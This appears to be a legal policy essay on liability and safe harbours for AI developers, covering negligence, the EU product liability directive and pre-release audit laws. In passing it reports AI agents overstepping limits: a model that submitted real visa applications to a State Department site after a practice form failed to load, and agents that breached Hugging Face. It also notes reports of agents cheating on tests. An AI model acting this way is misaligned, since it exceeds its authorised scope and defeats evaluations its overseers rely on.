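Under the RISE Act and the Texas defence, developers choose their own tests. Other proposals require an outside organisation to judge the work before the developer receives any protection. California's Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. In some versions of the bill, courts would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but an injured person could rebut that presumption with enough evidence of carelessness.

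Dean Ball proposed a larger reward in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers who opt in. Certified developers would gain protection from tort liability when customers misused their models. The protection would apply if an attacker used a certified developer's model to break into a hospital's network. It would be a poor fit for the dosing flaw, because a patient who asks a medical model about a dose is using it as intended.

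A presumption of reasonable care would formally change little in an ordinary negligence case, because the injured person already has to prove that the developer was careless. It could still influence jurors, who might trust an official certificate, and it could lead insurers to offer smaller settlements. Its effect would be greater if a statute required unusually strong evidence to overcome it, or if it applied where the developer would otherwise have to justify its design. Texas already grants defendants this presumption in state enforcement actions without requiring a certificate, but it does little when the alleged violation is intentional.

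Certification appeals to developers like Alder in large part because of its timing. A technically competent verifier could judge a partial fix before release, and if the verifier objected, Alder could improve the fix or delay the model. Without certification, Alder may have to wait for jurors to judge the same fix after someone has been injured.

Under these designs, a developer has to fix flaws to gain protection only if the verifier requires it. A strict verifier could refuse to certify a model with a serious unrepaired flaw, and withdraw the certificate if the developer left a new flaw unrepaired. A lax one could accept a well-written account of the problem instead. If developers chose and paid their verifiers, they would prefer lax ones. Issuers of mortgage securities similarly paid the credit-rating agencies, which gave top grades to many securities that later failed. Government could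 revoke a verifier's licence, but it might not learn that the verifier was lax until a certified model had caused harm.

### Protection for companies that report incidents

In the autumn of 2026 the White House began to consider protection for companies that report incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an episode that Anthropic disclosed in October. The company asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

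The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by requiring developers to disclose such incidents, though Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that its statement specified no penalties. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an account by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that in November the task force urged agencies to give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily reported cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. The task force argued that existing security standards might be out of date now that AI was strengthening attackers.

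Press accounts disagree about which companies this would protect. In CSIS's account, it would protect companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a discussion of how critical infrastructure providers could give details of attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026) adds that these providers included operators in banking, energy and emergency services. But Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website, says the protection was for AI companies. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) goes further, describing leniency towards AI companies whose models carry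 out cyberattacks.

A hospital that reports a break-in is a victim, but a developer that reports that its own model broke into the hospital may be responsible for the damage. The Reuters and CSIS accounts are more credible than a vendor's post and more consistent with what the White House did next.

Geller (2026), in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, reports that the White House issued a memo on 7 December telling regulators to "immediately review" their cybersecurity policies and encourage voluntary sharing. Agencies have 12 months to do this and should propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can create, according to Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*. The memo covers incidents that companies are not legally required to disclose. A 2015 law that protects companies when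 they share threat data is close to expiring, as Constantin (2026) noted in November in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*.

Stan adds that companies remain responsible for fixing the vulnerabilities they report. This is weaker than making repair a condition of protection, because a company that reported a weakness and then ignored it might breach a separate duty but keep its protection. Agencies could prevent this by withdrawing protection from companies that miss a repair deadline.

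Voluntary reporting might fill some gaps in mandatory rules. OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, but California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A voluntary scheme could encourage developers to report such incidents, provided it covers developers as well as their models' victims. It would not help with Alder's dosing flaw, which is unrelated to cybersecurity.

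### The environmental audit policy

The closest precedent is older than any of these designs and has a longer record. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began offering lower penalties to companies that found, disclosed and corrected their own violations of environmental law. It revised the policy in 2000. To receive the full reduction, a company has to satisfy nine conditions:

- It found the violation through an environmental audit or a system for managing compliance.
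- It found the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law already required.
- It disclosed the violation to the EPA in writing within 21 days.
- It acted before a regulator or private plaintiff was likely to have identified the violation anyway.
- It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days, and repaired any environmental damage.
- It took steps to prevent the violation from happening again.
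- It had not committed the same or a closely related violation at that facility in the previous three years, and the violation was not part of a wider pattern.
- The violation did not cause serious actual harm, create an imminent and substantial danger, or breach a specific order or agreement.
- It cooperated with the EPA.

Correction is therefore an express condition. A company that audits its plant, reports a leaking tank and leaves it leaking gets no reduction.

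The EPA divides a civil penalty into a gravity-based part, which reflects the seriousness of the violation, and a part that recovers whatever the company gained by breaking the law. The EPA waives the gravity-based part if a company meets all nine conditions, and reduces it by 75 per cent if the company meets all but systematic discovery. In both cases the agency can still recover the economic gain, such as the money a company saved by putting off buying a filter for five years. The EPA also generally does not recommend criminal prosecution of a company that qualifies.

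The policy reduces only the penalties the EPA itself would seek, so people whose water a factory contaminated can still sue the owner. Many states went further, passing laws that kept audit reports out of court or granted immunity for violations companies disclosed. The EPA opposed such laws, partly because secret audit reports could keep the public from learning about pollution.

Thousands of companies have used the policy, but not necessarily to disclose serious violations. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared self-disclosed violations with those the EPA had detected itself, and found that the typical self-disclosed violation was relatively minor, often a failure to report or keep records. Companies may have kept quiet about larger violations, corrected them without telling anyone, or run audits that were better at finding missing forms than illegal emissions.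 Missing forms can matter too, since firefighters rely on reports of the chemicals stored at a site.

This suggests that an AI safe harbour's success should not be measured by the number of published reports. A developer could disclose dozens of trivial failures, such as a model miscounting the letters in a word, and gain a reputation for openness without ever testing for the dangers that would cost the most to fix.

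Other studies are more favourable. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement measures or had immunity for what they disclosed. That supports the claim that legal protection encourages disclosure, but it also suggests that companies come forward more readily when they think a regulator might catch them. Sarah Stafford found something related for hazardous waste in *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007). Facilities that inspectors visited often were more likely to disclose, and inspectors were less likely to visit facilities that had disclosed. Some companies may therefore have disclosed violations to keep inspectors away.

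In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that facilities that reported their own violations and committed to self-policing went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. This is the best evidence that the policy rewarded more than reporting. But these companies chose to disclose, and the policy required them to correct what they found, so the study gives little reason to expect the same improvement from a legal protection like the Texas defence.

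The precedent has limits for AI. A factory audit can compare emissions with a number in a permit, and an engineer can usually tell when a tank has stopped leaking. No permit lists everything a language model must not say, and a developer may be unable to show that it has completely removed a flaw. An AI version of the policy would therefore need a standard of correction that developers could meet, perhaps reducing failures below a stated rate, restricting the affected use or withdrawing the model. AI developers in the United States also face far less inspection than chemical plants, and inspection was one of the pressures that made companies more willing to disclose.

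Such a policy would have mixed results for Alder. Alder looked for flaws systematically and published what it found, but its fix still fails in some conversations, so a regulator would have to decide whether it had corrected the flaw. Once a patient ended up in hospital, the exclusion for serious harm could disqualify Alder from any reduction in its fine. Whatever the regulator decided, the patient could still sue Alder for the hospital bill.

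## The view that developers should answer for what they ought to have found out

If the injured patients sued Alder and Birch in an American court today, they would most likely have to prove negligence. Birch could not defend itself merely by showing that it never noticed the dosing flaw, because constructive knowledge, meaning what it should have known, would also count against it. In practice this works as a duty to investigate.

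American courts have applied such a duty to manufacturers for more than a century. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), reproduced in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a car collapsed because one wheel was made of defective wood. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and did not know about the defect, but a reasonable inspection could have revealed it. New York's highest court held that buying from a reputable supplier did not excuse Buick from inspecting. A company that builds a medical assistant on another developer's model is in a similar position.

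### Borel and the duty to test

Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation containing asbestos, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. At the end of the day he blew the dust out of his nostrils by the handful. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and the other workers thought it dissolved in the lungs. In 1969 doctors diagnosed asbestosis, an irreversible lung disease, and a year later they found a cancer that asbestos causes. He died before the trial, and his widow continued his lawsuit.

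In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), asbestos manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court applying Texas law, rejected that argument. An English doctor had described a case of asbestosis in 1924, and American doctors had reported it in insulation workers by 1934. Even an expert witness for the manufacturers agreed that the danger was common knowledge in the 1930s. In 1947 a group of industrial hygienists recommended a limit on asbestos dust in the air. None of the manufacturers had ever tested how their products affected the workers who used them, or checked whether the dust exceeded that limit.

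The court upheld the verdict for Borel's widow. It held manufacturers to "the knowledge and skill of an expert", so they had to keep up with the science and test their own products. The amount of research had to match the danger, and a manufacturer could not simply wait for others to report a problem. By this reasoning, Birch would have to test a model that gives medical advice more thoroughly than one that suggests recipes. But a manufacturer had to warn only of dangers that it could reasonably foresee or that science could discover.

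The manufacturers relied on a 1945 survey of naval shipyards that had found only three cases of asbestosis among insulation workers. But 95 per cent of the workers in the survey had done the job for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear. In a study published in 1965, researchers examined 1,522 members of an insulation workers' union and found signs of asbestosis in almost half. A developer could make the same mistake if it tested its medical model in ten thousand short conversations and concluded that the model was safe, when the dosing flaw appears only in long ones.

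The jury in *Borel* also found that two of the manufacturers had not been negligent but were strictly liable for failing to warn of the same danger. The Fifth Circuit considered the two standards essentially similar in failure-to-warn cases and called the result "puzzling", but let it stand.

Courts have disagreed about whether strict liability should consider what a manufacturer could have known. In a group of Hawaii asbestos cases, courts held that evidence about the state of scientific knowledge was irrelevant to strict liability. The trial judge in *Anderson*, the California asbestos case, followed them and excluded the evidence. Two California appeal courts had reached opposite conclusions on the question, so the California Supreme Court took the case to settle it and ruled that manufacturers could present the evidence.

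New Jersey's highest court held in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984) that a manufacturer's liability for a missing warning depended on what was knowable at the time, but that the manufacturer had to prove the information was unavailable. The case concerned an antibiotic that had discoloured a child's teeth. Putting the same burden of proof on AI developers would help people injured by a model, because the developer has the model, the test records and most of the people who could explain them.

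### Judging the people who build models

Bryan Choi, a law professor, argues in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that much AI policy wrongly focuses on a system's technical features, such as the computing power used to train it. He says such rules let engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause. A negligence case would instead examine how carefully people designed, tested, released and maintained the system.

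It would also have to settle how much those people should know. Under the ordinary standard of reasonable care, courts compare a person with others doing similar work. They might expect someone who builds models to have the equivalent of a doctorate in machine learning, but expect less of someone who cleans training data. Ignorance of a commonly used technique would be no excuse, but a developer would not have to adopt research that is not yet well established in practice. Birch might therefore be negligent for skipping long conversations, but probably not for failing to use a new interpretability method that only a few laboratories had tried.

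A developer that follows industry practice can still be liable under this standard, because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm, partly because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. The court decided that tugs should have carried such radios, even though few did at the time.

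Choi doubts that AI developers agree enough about good practice for reasonable care to work well. According to the main federal guidance on AI risk, there is no consensus on how to measure that risk. He suggests that *customary care*, a standard from medicine and law, may fit better. Under this standard, a doctor is negligent only for departing from an established professional custom, and may follow a minority school of thought where doctors disagree. AI experts would have to testify in court about their field's customs, and developers could still be liable for obviously unacceptable practices.

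Customary care can excuse a failure shared by a whole industry, which is a serious weakness here. If no laboratory tested medical models on long conversations, Birch would have followed the custom by not doing so either. The asbestos manufacturers could have made the same defence, since none of them had warned insulation workers during Borel's career. The exception for obviously bad practice might not help, because a practice that every competitor follows rarely looks obviously bad. Medicine also has licensing, long training and professional discipline behind its customs, whereas AI developers set theirs while competing to release products.

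### Ramakrishnan's qualified defence of negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School defends negligence as the main basis of liability for general-purpose models, although he wants courts to change it and regulators to supplement it. Most other legal scholars who write about AI liability have wanted to replace negligence with something stricter.

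One of his reasons is that negligence can cover more cases than product liability, which applies only to products that someone has sold or distributed. Negligence can also cover harm that a developer causes by letting thieves steal a model's weights or by using a dangerous model inside the company. It can cover the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents too, even though the agents came out of a testing environment and OpenAI had not sold them to anyone.

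Another reason is that negligence takes account of a model's benefits, even to people who pay little or nothing for them. Ramakrishnan considers how freely a model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it has reason to make the model refuse far too often. If it must pay only when its decision to allow such answers was unjustified, its interests are closer to the public's. This argument is persuasive for information that most people use well, but weaker for the dosing flaw, because nobody benefits from a wrong dose. Even so, a developer that feared any liability for doses might block the subject altogether.

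He does not think the difficulty of understanding models is a reason to abandon negligence. When someone sues a carmaker, courts look at the company's policies, its release decisions and the vehicle's accident record. They also don't need to explain how an employee's brain works to judge whether the employer was careless in hiring or supervising that person. Likewise, a jury could decide that Birch should have run more tests even if jurors never learned why the model stopped taking the kidney disease into account.

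The patient would still have to show that better testing would have prevented the injury. Gabriel Weil argues that this will often be very hard with opaque models. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often accept weaker evidence of causation when a defendant was clearly careless. For example, if a manufacturer failed to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the user would have followed the warning. Birch's patient has better evidence than most, because Alder found the same flaw through testing. If no other developer had found the flaw, the patient would need an expert to work out what the missing tests would have shown.

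Finding that expert could be difficult. Many people with the right knowledge have worked for the leading laboratories, may own shares in them, or need their permission to study new models. To address this, Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioural malfunction" doctrine. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the case could go to a jury, which could find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. The idea extends *res ipsa loquitur*, an old doctrine that lets jurors infer negligence from the kind of accident that happened.

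His clearest examples are a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide and one that confirms a psychotic user's delusions. He distinguishes a medical model that invents plainly false information from one that suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. The dosing flaw falls between these. The recommended dose might look normal by itself, but a pharmacist who read the whole conversation would see at once that it ignored the kidney disease. If a judge treated this as a malfunction and applied the stronger version, Birch would have to prove that it was careful, and it would have no tests to cite as evidence.

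Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence gives better incentives than strict liability when a disaster could bankrupt the developer. In one of his examples, a developer worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm, and can choose between three safety programmes:

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk of disaster | Cost plus expected loss to the developer if always liable |
|---|---|---|---|
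| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million |

The last column follows from his figures, given that the developer cannot lose more than the $5 billion it has. Under strict liability, the basic programme would be the cheapest for the developer. If courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, that programme would become the cheapest, because it would remove the liability for $50 million. The comprehensive programme is best for society, but if courts demanded it, the developer would again save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Negligence therefore helps in this example only if the court sets a standard that costs the developer less to meet than to ignore.

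Ramakrishnan accepts that liability alone is inadequate for harm on this scale, and that negligence law can discourage developers from looking for dangers. He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that caused harm and had not hired independent investigators. But he concludes that regulators, or independent experts with legal powers, must check developers' work before anyone gets hurt. In 2024 he wrote that detailed regulation might be premature, but he now thinks that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

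### Bathaee's sliding scale

In most negligence cases, courts consider whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. Yavar Bathaee, a lawyer with a degree in computer engineering, argued in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) that this test does not work when even a system's creator cannot tell how it reaches its decisions. He proposed that courts adjust their tests according to how transparent a system is and how closely people supervise it. He preferred this to minimum transparency standards, which he thought might prohibit better systems, and to general strict liability, which he thought would deter new companies.

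| | Transparent system | Opaque system |
|---|---|---|
| **More supervision** | Courts apply the usual tests of intent and causation. | Relying on a system without understanding it becomes evidence about the creator's or user's intent and about whether the harm was foreseeable. |
| **Less supervision** | Courts relax those tests and ask whether the creator or user took reasonable care in designing, testing, limiting, monitoring and deploying the system. | Liability is broad. The creator or user bears the risks of the system's opacity, and the court asks whether it was reasonable to deploy it at all. |

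In the first combination, a judge might consult a transparent program before sentencing someone. The judge can see how the program reached its recommendation and remains responsible for the sentence. For supervised but opaque systems, Bathaee imagines a bank that uses AI to value homes and sells investments based on the mortgages. If the values are wrong, a court can ask whether the bank ignored implausible results or failed to set up reasonable tests. Continuing to rely on the system blindly might even amount to recklessness or wilful blindness.

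Bathaee compares a less supervised AI system to an employee. Employers can be liable for hiring, training or supervising someone carelessly, even if they did not intend what the employee did. If the system is transparent, a court can examine how it makes decisions to judge whether its creator or user took reasonable care.

Bathaee's standard is most demanding for opaque systems that act with little supervision. He argues that deploying such a system without understanding it may be enough to show a lack of reasonable care. The court would ask whether harm of that sort was a foreseeable consequence of letting an opaque system act by itself, not whether the developer could have predicted the particular harm. He describes this test as "conceivability, not foreseeability". In especially dangerous settings, such as medical procedures or closely connected financial markets, he would hold the creator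 or user liable even without negligence. Where the law requires someone to justify a decision, a person who relied on an autonomous opaque system would have to prove that the decision was justified.

This comes close to making duties depend directly on understanding. A developer that made its system more transparent could move from broad liability towards the usual tests, which are harder for plaintiffs to satisfy. But the better it understood the system, the harder it would be to claim that a particular failure had surprised it.

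The scale is harder to apply to today's models than the table suggests. All frontier models are largely opaque, so differences in supervision would decide most cases. A pharmacist who checks each recommended dose supervises Alder's model, but a patient who asks about a dose at home may have no way to judge the answer, and the developer may not know which of them is using the model. Conceivability is also a very broad test for a model that can discuss almost anything, because almost any harm is conceivable. The case would then depend on whether it was reasonable to deploy the model.

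### The European Union's presumption and defence

The European Union has combined strict liability with a test of what science could have discovered. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and expressly treats software as a product. Member states must have national laws in force by 9 December 2026. As corrected in May 2026, the directive applies to products first supplied or used commercially in the EU after 8 December, while the old rules still cover earlier ones. An older model could come under the new rules if its developer later modified it substantially, because the directive's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, treat such a modification as a new release.

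An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

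Proving a defect in an AI model could be very difficult, so the directive helps claimants in several ways. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, Article 9 lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, in an easily understandable form where that is proportionate. Under Article 10(2), the court must presume a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
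- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. This is close to Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, except that the court presumes a defect rather than letting a jury infer carelessness.

Article 10(4) goes further for complex products. A court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant still faces excessive difficulty in proving them after disclosure but shows that what they cannot prove is at least likely. Under the recitals, machine learning is one source of such difficulty, and claimants need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to establish it. A developer therefore cannot defeat a claim simply because nobody can explain the model, though it can contest the difficulty and rebut the presumption.

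Knowledge matters again under Article 11(1)(e), often called the development risk defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. According to the recitals, courts should judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the manufacturer knew. This standard is more demanding than Choi's, under which a reasonable developer need not follow cutting-edge research. It also means that one company's publication affects other companies' defences. Once Alder's report is public, Birch can hardly argue that the flaw was undiscoverable.

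The relevant period can extend well past the release date. The defence refers to the time of release and to the period in which the product remained under the manufacturer's control, while the recitals mention only the period of control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers and keeps updating it may stay in control for years. If researchers publish a way to detect the dosing flaw six months after the model's release, the defence becomes much weaker for later injuries.

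Courts will also have to decide what counts as discovering a defect. An English court considered a version of this question under the 1985 rules in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus but, for part of the period, had no test to identify the infected bags. The court refused the defence because the risk was known, even though nobody could find the virus in a particular bag. If EU courts reasoned this way about AI, developers could not use the defence for a known kind of failure, such as inventing medical facts, even if they could not predict which conversation would produce it. They might still be able to use it for a new kind of failure.

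National law can remove the defence. Article 18 lets member states keep existing rules that deny it if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new rules for specific categories of product, if the rules are proportionate and serve the public interest. Under the 1985 law, Finland and Luxembourg denied the defence for all products, while Spain denied it for food and medicines. The same failure could therefore lead to compensation in one member state and not in another.

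Alder and Birch would probably both have to pay under the directive. Birch could not use the defence, because ordinary testing revealed the flaw. Alder could not use it either, because it had discovered the flaw itself. Alder's published warning might affect how much safety users were entitled to expect, but its careful testing alone would not be a defence.

### When a competent developer could not have found the danger

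Suppose Alder had tested its medical model extensively and fixed every fault it found. After release, the model misreads a dose when a patient pastes in laboratory results with the columns in an unusual order. No tester had tried such an input, no researcher had described the error, and nobody can explain it. A negligence claim requires showing that Alder should have done something differently. Weil argues that this may be impossible to show when current science cannot predict or prevent a model's behaviour.

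One reply is that Alder needed to foresee only the general kind of harm, as with the model that hacks into bank accounts to make money. Choi argues that a developer probably remains responsible for "sending out a volatile system without proper controls". Any competent developer of a medical model knows that the model may recommend a wrong dose. The developer can also find out how much of the model's real use its tests represent, and how often new kinds of failure appear late in testing. If testers are finding a new dangerous failure every day, the developer has good reason to expect more after release.

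Ramakrishnan adds that releasing a model can itself be negligent. He relies on *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug. Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use, even if it warns of the danger. By analogy, if a developer cannot reduce a serious risk that its model will behave dangerously, that is a reason not to release the model. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer who used this inability as a defence would risk punitive damages, and he found no case in which a developer had tried it.

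Developers have defended their precautions. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to release a model before Google released a rival. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health. A jury can consider whether the testing was adequate without knowing why the model produced any particular sentence.

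The reply works best against a developer that releases a dangerous model with little benefit or little testing. It is weaker against Alder, because the rule in *Lance* concerns drugs that nobody should take, not a medical model that helps thousands of people for each one it harms. Courts may also be reluctant to decide whether a whole product should exist, and they sometimes rule that a manufacturer has no duty on that point.

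A court can consider precautions short of withholding the model. Alder could have limited it to pharmacists at first, blocked questions about doses or released it gradually while monitoring for errors. An injured patient could argue that a careful company, knowing how little it understood the model, would have taken one of these steps. The jury could then consider a specific precaution even if nobody could have found the flaw. But if the jurors decide that Alder's wider release was reasonable, the patient receives no compensation for the injury.

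## The view that release should require demonstrated understanding

In a negligence case, a court can order compensation only after someone has been hurt. A release condition applies earlier, and its strictest form keeps a model off the market until the developer shows that it can predict and explain what the model will do.

Neither the European Union nor any American state makes release depend on understanding in this sense. The EU and some states have created some of the legal mechanisms such a requirement would need, and several proposals in 2026 went further.

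### Why compensation can come too late

Damages work tolerably well for the dosing flaw, because a patient who ends up in hospital can sue and may recover the bill. They work much less well when a model helps someone make a nerve agent that kills 150 people. Money cannot compensate the people who died, and after a larger disaster the developer might go bankrupt before paying for most of the harm, as in Ramakrishnan's example.

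The economist Steven Shavell gave the general form of this argument in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Rules that apply in advance are useful because a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, or may never be sued. The case for relying on lawsuits instead is that companies usually know more about their own risks than regulators do, and courts cost money only when there is a dispute. Frontier AI is unusual because the developer only partly understands its own product. Regulators know even less, so supporters of a release condition want the developer to produce the evidence and the regulator to judge it.

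The argument so far justifies some check before release, which could simply be a set of tests. The case for requiring understanding also depends on the claim that nobody can safely stage the events that matter most. A tester can ask a model about nerve agents but can't safely give it control of a power grid to see what it does. To predict what the model would do in such situations, a developer has to reason from behaviour it has already seen, which requires some account of why the model acts as it does. Amodei wrote in 2025 that future systems would be so central to the economy and national security that he considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well people can look inside it.

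The New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter in which the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on frontier labs to eliminate the risk of a catastrophe from building highly capable systems "before solving problems of alignment and safety". The lawmakers cited reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies.

The argument is about disasters, so it gives little reason to hold back a recipe assistant. Most of the proposals therefore cover a short list of catastrophic risks and a few very large companies. They would not apply to Alder's and Birch's medical models.

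### What current laws require

California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies mainly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. No official reviews the model before release. A developer that reported that its tests covered few of the relevant situations and that it could not explain the results would still comply with the law, provided that this was true and its own framework allowed the release.

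The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 6 July the governor of Illinois signed the first state law to require independent annual audits of large AI developers. The audits begin in 2028. The House passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Most of the law's other duties closely follow California's and New York's, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

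Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, have no financial interest in the developer, and see unredacted documents. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency, describes any material departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*.

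An auditor can therefore certify that a company did what it promised without deciding whether the promise was adequate. Suppose Birch grew large enough to fall under the Act. Its framework would have to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe how it assessed them, but Birch would choose the thresholds and the tests. If it promised to ask its model twenty chemistry questions and did so, it could receive a clean audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from disclosure to independent verification, which is fair if verification means checking that a company followed its own framework.

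A statute that relies on companies' frameworks therefore has any gaps that the frameworks have. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that legislators increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. They assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries.

The European Union comes closer to a release condition. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets them show compliance. A developer that signs the code must set criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin, and may go ahead only if the model meets them. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a report justifying that decision and describing conditions under which the justification would fail. METR's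 *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample document written to match the code, has headings for the evaluation team's qualifications, the rigour of the evaluations, independent assessors and monitoring after release.

Under this system, a developer must give reasons for expecting the model to be safe, and those reasons must withstand some scrutiny. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the developer initially chooses its own criteria and does not need the AI Office's approval before release. It can also base its reasons on tests alone, without explaining how the model works inside.

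### Proposals to let government block a model

The US federal government has so far asked only for voluntary access to models before release, under an executive order that Quartz describes. One proposal would make evaluation by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, mandatory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that CAISI could not block deployment under this plan, and that a developer could release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing.

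The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill announced on 23 July, is more demanding. Its duties increase with the size of the developer, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Large developers would undergo annual compliance audits, much as in Illinois, and the very largest would also face continuing assessment by licensed private verifiers. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, says a verifier would judge whether the developer's framework, if properly followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. Birch's twenty chemistry questions would probably fail that standard. According to BillTrack50, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model in an emergency, but only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

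Anthropic (2026) published its own *Advanced AI Framework* in June. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of these worse. Every six months a developer would publish a report on the risk that remained after its safeguards, with enough reasoning for outsiders to reach a similar conclusion. An independent evaluator would then publish a review of that report and state any disagreement. Anthropic offers several ways to give an agency power over unsafe models. In the main one, the agency could act if:

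- the developer had not completed and published the required documents or evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access; or
- the developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from deploying more models until it corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. One optional safeguard would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

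Lack of understanding is not among the listed grounds for blocking a release. Suppose a well-qualified evaluator with all the time and access it wants reports that nobody can tell whether the model would help a terrorist. The evaluator has not found a significant risk, and none of the other grounds applies. A rule that required demonstrated understanding before release would keep the model off the market. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency might have to allow the release unless the evaluator was willing to call the uncertainty itself a significant risk.

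A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that leaked in October, put more of the burden on government. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. The court would have decided every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have had to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode observed that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. Evaluators would also have certified themselves.

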